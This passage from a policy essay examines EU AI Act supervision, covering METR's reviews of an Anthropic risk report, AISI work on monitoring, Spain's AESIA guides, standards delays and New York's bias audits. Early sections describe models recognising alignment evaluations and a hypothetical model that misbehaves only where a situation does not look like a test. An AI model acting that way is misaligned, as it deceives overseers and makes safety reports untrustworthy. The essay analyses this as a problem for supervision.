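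Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows the kind of evidence a supervisor has to judge. More than 60 pages deal with misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The section's argument consists of eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment of an unknown kind is very unlikely. The claim about unknown misalignment rests on four arguments, which draw on Anthropic's experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of their behaviour. A reviewer has to judge how probable each step is and whether the steps support the conclusion, whereas a checklist would only establish that all eight claims are present.

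In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it did neither. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

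This kind of reassurance weakens as models become more capable. It also requires someone to keep measuring capabilities, which METR finds increasingly difficult. The title of a November post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also states that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

More access helps reviewers, but only up to a point. For a second assessment, on whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, METR received a private version of the risk report and extensive other data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risks had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The AI Office needs to know whether a company has reached its own threshold when it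 reads a model report under the Code.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic withheld from the public most of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Even with the full evidence, METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it, because much of it had several plausible interpretations. The AI Office has a legal right to information that METR has to negotiate for, but even with all the evidence, it would have the same difficulty interpreting it.

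Developers commonly monitor an AI system by having another one read its actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that suspects this might behave well because it expects to be watched.

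A hypothetical example shows how this could mislead a supervisor. A company runs 1,000 tests, and the model identifies 960 of them as likely tests. It misbehaves in none of those 960, but in four of the other 40. The company can correctly report a rate of 0.4 per cent, and a reviewer who checked only that the report was signed, dated and complete would accept it. In real use, where fewer situations would look like tests, the rate might be closer to four in 40, or 10 per cent. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 23 per cent. The 40 tests may also differ from the others in some other way that explains the result.

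The forced-error test in the Spanish guides has a similar weakness when officials know about the test. An organisation can deal with this by mixing the errors into realistic practice sessions. Disguising a test is much harder when the model has been trained on a great deal of text about how companies test models.

### Is sandbox knowledge usable here?

Supporters of the sandboxes can point to the AI Office's work so far. It has asked companies who has access to their models, how they follow up on outside advice, how many incidents they have had and what they changed afterwards. An official from AESIA or the Bundesnetzagentur could have drafted most of these questions and could judge whether the replies were complete. The July hack also began with a poorly secured test environment, and good procedures can reduce that problem without anyone understanding how a model works internally. The AI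 Office now also supervises ordinary products, including chatbots and assistants that raise the same questions about documentation and human oversight as the systems in Spain.

Sceptics can reply that the leading companies will soon have excellent paperwork, if they do not already, but that the important question is whether their claims are true. METR's specialists could not answer it even with the full internal report, and an official with experience of CV-ranking software would be less likely to. Another open letter that Uuk summarises, from three policy groups and several researchers, argues that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify it.

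The disagreement is about whether the AI Office mainly lacks information or mainly lacks the ability to judge it. In the autumn of 2026 it lacked information, since it was still asking how many incidents there had been, and sandbox methods can put such facts in order with few resources. The lack of information will matter less as the replies come in. To supervise the few companies at the frontier, the AI Office will then need people who can design tests that a model does not recognise as tests and run them safely, and it cannot get these people from the sandboxes.

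The supporters have the better case when it comes to the remaining providers. Most models do not pose systemic risks, and their providers mainly need to write adequate documentation and publish a proper summary of their training data. National authorities have no power over these companies, but they could lend the AI Office a few experienced officials to check these documents. The Office's own specialists would then have more time for the few companies Touzet wants it to concentrate on.

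## Whether early templates could fix weak practices in place

EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules in 2026 partly because the technical standards behind them were late. The delay gives standards writers more time, but it also means Spain's guides will probably remain the most detailed official advice on many of the requirements for longer than planned. Companies may build their compliance work around the guides, including the weak tests in them, and later find it expensive to change. This is known as lock-in, where an early practice persists because of the cost of switching, even when a better one exists.

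### One standard by October 2026

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European organisations responsible for the standards, to deliver them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, the European Parliamentary Research Service reports. In October 2025 they agreed to let a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. They aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

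EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to appear. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) reports that it was adopted on 12 July 2026 and became a harmonised standard on 14 October. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), the Commission announced on 19 October that it had cited the standard in the Official Journal. The other standards were still in development in October.

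EN 18286 sets out how a company in any sector should organise its work. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) links it to Article 17 of the AI Act, which Spain's guide 4 covers. Providers still have no harmonised standard for testing accuracy, robustness, or whether their staff can oversee the system in practice. The Spanish guides' examples are weakest in these areas.

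Under the original timetable, companies would have had less than eight months between the publication of the guides and the first high-risk rules. They now have almost two years for Annex III systems and more than two and a half years for products under Annex I. If the remaining standards appear by the end of 2026 and the Commission again takes three months to cite them, companies will have about eight months to switch before December 2027. Another delay would use up some or all of that time.

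The postponement could also reduce lock-in. Without it, companies would have had to comply in August 2026 with little but interim advice, and many would have copied whatever was available. A cautious company can now wait for the standards. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels mainly gained time. That time helps prevent lock-in if the standards arrive before most companies have settled on a method.

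KPMG's *La propuesta de Reglamento Ómnibus Digital sobre inteligencia artificial (IA)* (2026) says many firms, especially large or international ones, had already begun to set up risk management and other procedures for high-risk systems to meet the original dates. They had coordinated this work with the rules in other regions, so they probably did not rely on the Spanish guides alone. A small Spanish firm is more likely to have relied only on those guides.

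### From Spain to Brussels

AESIA writes on its download page that the guides "will provide a basis for the Commission's working group" preparing European guides. A weak example in them could then spread from Spain to the whole EU without anyone examining it again.

There is no public account of what the working group has taken from the guides. The Commission's draft guidelines on classification and its sandbox rules mostly deal with other subjects. Spanish influence would be easiest to recognise in the simplified documentation form for smaller companies and the template for monitoring plans, but the Commission has published neither. AESIA's statement shows what Spain expected, but it is not yet known whether that happened.

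The Commission's guidance could in turn reach companies through the standards. CEN and CENELEC are preparing an overview of how the AI standards fit together. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* notes that this overview will refer to Commission guidelines where appropriate. It will contain no requirements and give no presumption of conformity, but a company new to the subject may well read it first.

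Outsiders would find it hard to trace an idea along this path. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the writing of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). According to a European Ombudsman document, the complainant had earlier asked the Commission which transparency rules apply to CEN and CENELEC and how varied the experts on the AI committee are.

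The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) argues that the AI Act creates a system for experiments, which determines whose knowledge counts and how lessons spread. On this view, the choice of 12 companies for a Spanish pilot could affect rules far beyond Spain. But the article cautions that much of the system has not yet been put into practice.

### How lock-in could happen

A hypothetical start-up sells software for ranking job applicants. In early 2026 it downloads AESIA's checklists and copies a measure from one of the worked examples, the area under the ROC curve, which can be high even when most of a system's warnings are wrong. The start-up builds a database that stores one score for each version of its software, trains two employees to fill it in and shows the scores to customers. In 2027 a European standard calls for the rates at which suitable women and suitable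 men reach the shortlist. The start-up cannot calculate these rates from its stored scores and has deleted the individual test results, so it would have to collect new data and rerun the tests. Keeping the old measure and adding a paragraph arguing that it is good enough would be cheaper.

Consultants could make the same choice for many companies at once. The consultancy Management Solutions covered the guides in *Informe normativa 4T25*, its review of new rules in the last quarter of 2025. Passing on official advice is harmless, but consultancies might next sell a training course on the 12 spreadsheets, and then a fixed-price package for completing them. A rival that offered harder tests would have to charge more and would bring its clients bad news more often. Clients who only want a complete file would choose the package, and the profession would fill with people who know the spreadsheets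 well but have never needed to ask what the spreadsheets leave out.

A standards committee that has missed two deadlines needs text quickly, and a published guide that several authorities have reviewed is a convenient place to start. Members might then argue over the guide's wording and never discuss whether another measure would be better than the one it recommends. Once the Commission cited the standard, companies using that measure would gain a presumption of conformity, and an inspector would find it much harder to ask for more. This would do the most damage, because it would give a weak practice legal force. There is no public evidence that it has happened.

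AESIA could also become reluctant to criticise its own advice. If an inspector finds that the start-up's test is poor, the start-up can point out that the test came from AESIA's guide. AESIA can still reject the test because its guides are not binding, but it would have to admit that its example was wrong, and a fine would look unfair. The inspector might therefore ask only for a small addition to the file. Other companies would hear of this and conclude that the old test is enough.

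### New York's bias audits

New York City has the best-documented example of companies complying with a fixed form of AI testing. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the audit, and notify candidates (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

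The auditor must at least calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The ratio is the share of a group that the tool selects, divided by the share it selects from the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool selects 30 per cent of men and 24 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum ratio.

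Some tools score candidates and leave the selection to the employer. The auditor of such a tool compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Before the law took effect, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) warned in *Local Law 144* that this measure ignores much of the distribution and cannot reliably detect bias. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The ratio of the two shares is 1, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the top 100, and 80 of them are men, women's chance of an interview is a quarter of men's.

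The city kept the measure. Filippi and colleagues worked for the audit firm Holistic AI, which later produced about a fifth of the published reports. Experts can evidently know that a form is weak and still supply it, because the law requires it and clients will pay for it.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, compiled the results of every public audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Their dataset covers 116 audits from 44 reports. Nearly every audit covered only the groups that the law requires as a minimum, although employers also discriminate by age, disability and pregnancy.

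The data were often poor. Sixteen per cent of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, and sometimes the auditors had generated the applicants' scores at random. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when it did not know the sex or race of most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by this firm in which a tool had failed.

Missing information of this kind affected 83 per cent of the audits, and it can change a result substantially. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, but another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the true ratio would be 0.6. On extreme assumptions like these, 70 per cent of the ratios researchers could check might be below 0.8. If the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure would be 28 per cent. The published ratios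 alone cannot show which figure is closer to the truth.

An industry also formed around the law, with three firms producing 56 per cent of the reports. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work for the audit company Eticas, describe adapting their broader method to the law's specific requirements and turning it into software. They also set out the law's limitations so that other cities could avoid them.

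The closest thing to direct evidence of lock-in comes from the second year of reports. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and almost all kept the same auditor and type of data. This is consistent with lock-in, but also with satisfied clients renewing their contracts.

### What employers chose not to publish

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 students searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers their software, and outsiders cannot check.

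Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. The tools may have been unusually fair, or clients may have withheld poor results. In a companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024), staff of audit firms said that many tools on the market would fall below 0.8 and that some clients had paid for an audit and then kept it private. The study drew on interviews with 16 people working within the audit system and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective system.

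Weak enforcement let this continue. The city's consumer protection department examined 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors reviewing the same companies found at least 17 possible violations, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. The department has promised to do better, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, an article by the audit firm DCI Consulting.

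### What a fixed test can miss

*Applied and Filtered* (2026) applied a New York-style test to Barcelona Activa, a Spanish public employment agency. Women made up 51.5 per cent of registrants and 49.8 per cent of hires, a difference that was not statistically significant. The system would have passed an audit limited to these totals. A stage-by-stage analysis found five disparities. For full-time jobs, for example, the ratio between the sexes' shortlisting rates was 0.758, and pay gaps persisted within 15 of 20 sectors.

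A company following the Spanish guides could find such gaps, since AESIA asks for results by group and lists many ways to compare them. But a company whose template had space for only one overall figure would probably miss the gaps.

A fixed test can also become outdated. An AI agent that screens applicants might demand extra evidence from some groups more often than from others. *AgentFairBench* (2026) includes a way to measure this and notes that current New York audits do not examine it. The law's formulas suit software that scores or selects people, but an agent can treat applicants unfairly before it scores or selects them.

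Officials also cannot solve the problem by picking the best test available today. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) ran ten bias tests on ten of the most advanced models. The tests agreed that the models were biased, but their rankings were statistically indistinguishable from random. If an official template required only one of these tests, the choice of test would largely decide which model looked fairest.

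### How far New York resembles Europe

| | New York's bias audits | Spain's guides | Forms in the Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Compulsory for employers within scope | Advice only | Voluntary; signatories can use the Code to show compliance |
| What is fixed | Formulas and groups | Topics and documents, with measures as examples | Topics and documents |
| Who tests | Independent auditor | Usually the provider | Provider, in most cases with outside evaluators |
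| Who sees the results | The public, if the employer publishes them | The authority, on request | The AI Office |

New York's formulas stayed in use because they were law, so employers could add to them but not replace them with something better. Spanish companies can drop AESIA's measures at any time, so the guides themselves probably pose less danger than New York's formulas did. The New York case is a closer parallel to what could happen if the same measures entered a harmonised standard or an official EU form.

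Europe's position is worse in other ways. New York's auditors are at least formally independent, and researchers discovered the random data because some reports were public. Most providers of Annex III systems will assess themselves and keep their files private. A poor test could spread among them for years before anyone outside noticed.

The AI Act requires providers to register the systems that they exempt from the high-risk rules, so the authorities will know about at least some of the companies that say the rules do not apply to them. This is one clear advantage over New York, where nobody could count such companies.

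### Privacy notices

Research on privacy, some of which Wright and colleagues review, offers a weaker parallel because most of it concerns notices to the public rather than files for a regulator. Privacy rules often expect people to read how a company uses their data and then make a choice, but reading all these notices would take each person hundreds of hours a year. Researchers have also found companies making the information so hard to find that exercising one's rights became a "scavenger hunt", so a company can produce every notice and still leave people with little real protection.

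An AI Act inspector is better placed than a website visitor, because the inspector knows the law and can demand more information. The two are more alike if an authority is so short of staff that its inspectors check only whether a file looks complete.

### The case for publishing imperfect guides

AESIA's strongest defence is that companies without guidance may do nothing, or do something worse. New York's experience partly supports this. The city specified the formulas but left auditors or standard-setters to decide how to access a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. This freedom allowed random scores and did not generally lead to better methods. It also allowed reports in so many formats that Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date of a tool's first use in 86 per cent of the audits.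 Their recommendations include a standard format.

A minimum doesn't stop a good auditor from doing more. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) added criteria on governance and risk assessment to the ratios the New York law requires. But few of the published audits covered more groups than the law required, so auditors' freedom to do more is not much protection on its own.

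Companies will probably move from the guides to harmonised standards, because only the standards give a presumption of conformity. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) draws on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI, and describes such standards as the cornerstone of efficient compliance with the Act. Makers of biometric systems will have the strongest reason to switch, because they can avoid an outside assessment by applying the standards in full. A maker of recruitment software assesses its own product either way. It would gain legal certainty from the standards, but may decide that a free guide it already uses is good enough.

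AESIA also left itself room to revise its guides. They are only advice, and AESIA promised to update them after the Omnibus. It is unclear whether that update has appeared. A few months' delay would be understandable, since AESIA may want to wait for the standards to avoid revising everything twice. But the known editions date from December 2025 and still contain the outdated advice on machinery.

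On balance, Spain was right to publish the guides. Most of their content is ordinary good practice, such as dating test reports and recording who approved a change, and companies could follow it for 20 years without harm. The risk comes from the measures in the worked examples, the checklist levels that companies can reach by finishing a procedure regardless of its results, and any part that the Commission copies into its own forms. The simplified form for smaller companies needs particular care because Article 11 of the AI Act obliges notified bodies to accept it. An assessor could still demand further tests, but could not reject the form for requiring too little information.

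### Making a template easy to replace

An expiry date would be stronger than a revision date, which shows how old a guide is but doesn't require anyone to act. AESIA could state on each guide that it lapses six months after the matching standard appears in the Official Journal, starting with guide 4, whose matching standard now exists. A list of changes would also help companies that used the first edition quickly see which tests to repeat.

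The most useful safeguard is for companies to keep individual test results. If the start-up had stored each applicant's score, the correct answer and the relevant group, it could have calculated almost any new measure in an afternoon and would have had no reason to defend the old one. Information about sex or ethnic origin is sensitive, and data protection law limits how long a company may keep it. A company could replace names with codes and restrict access, or ask a trusted outside body to hold the data.

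Authorities can also avoid binding themselves to their own advice. AESIA could state in each guide that following it does not determine whether a system complies, and that it may ask for other tests. It could also promise not to fine a company for relying on an example that AESIA later corrects, provided the company repeats the test within a set time. The company would then risk little by switching to the corrected example, and AESIA would find it easier to admit a mistake.

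### The Code of Practice

The forms for general-purpose models could last even longer, because companies have no standards to switch to. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any. For high-risk systems, almost three and a half years passed between the request for standards and the first citation. At that pace, a request in January 2027 would lead to the first cited standard for general-purpose models in mid-2030. The Commission presents the Code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, although following it gives companies no presumption of conformity.

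More detailed forms are already appearing. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the part of the Code on who within a company is responsible for systemic risk. The Code requires providers to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that it works. The report adds a detailed checklist, which may well be good advice because it draws on practice in other safety-critical industries. But a company could complete much of it by naming people. The AI Office would learn more by asking when and why one of those people last delayed a release.

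The Code does not require a particular test, so it is unlikely to spread a bad measure as a worked example could. Accepting the risk tiers that each company writes for itself is more likely to become a lasting habit at the AI Office. If the Office approves reports on that basis for three years, a company will reasonably object when the Office suddenly asks for a stricter tier.

This is easier to correct than the Spanish case because the AI Office supervises only a few companies with the most capable models and can write to each of them directly. Their models also improve so quickly that old tests soon become too easy, and the companies have to replace them anyway. A recruitment firm is under no such pressure and could use the same test for ten years.

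### Signs to watch for

Several events over the next two years should show whether early practices are hardening:

| Event | Would suggest lock-in | Would suggest none |
|---|---|---|
| AESIA's next edition of the guides | The weak examples remain, with no list of changes | AESIA replaces them and explains why |
| Companies' response to EN 18286 | They keep guide 4 as their main reference | They move to the standard |
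| The Commission's monitoring template, due by September 2027 | It asks whether procedures exist | It also asks for results, such as error rates by group |
| Standards on accuracy and robustness | They repeat measures from the guides without giving reasons | The committee publishes the alternatives it considered |
| First inspections after December 2027 | Authorities accept any file that follows a guide | They sometimes demand better tests |

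Companies may keep a practice because it works, so none of these would be conclusive. The clearest evidence would come after AESIA corrected an example. If it replaced the ROC area in 2027 and most new Spanish files still relied on that measure in 2029, the effort of switching would be a likely explanation. Inspectors could then compare the Spanish files with those from companies elsewhere in the EU that had never used the guides. If those companies relied on the measure just as often, the habit would have come from the profession rather than the Spanish guides. AESIA could publish annual counts of the files that use each measure without naming any company.
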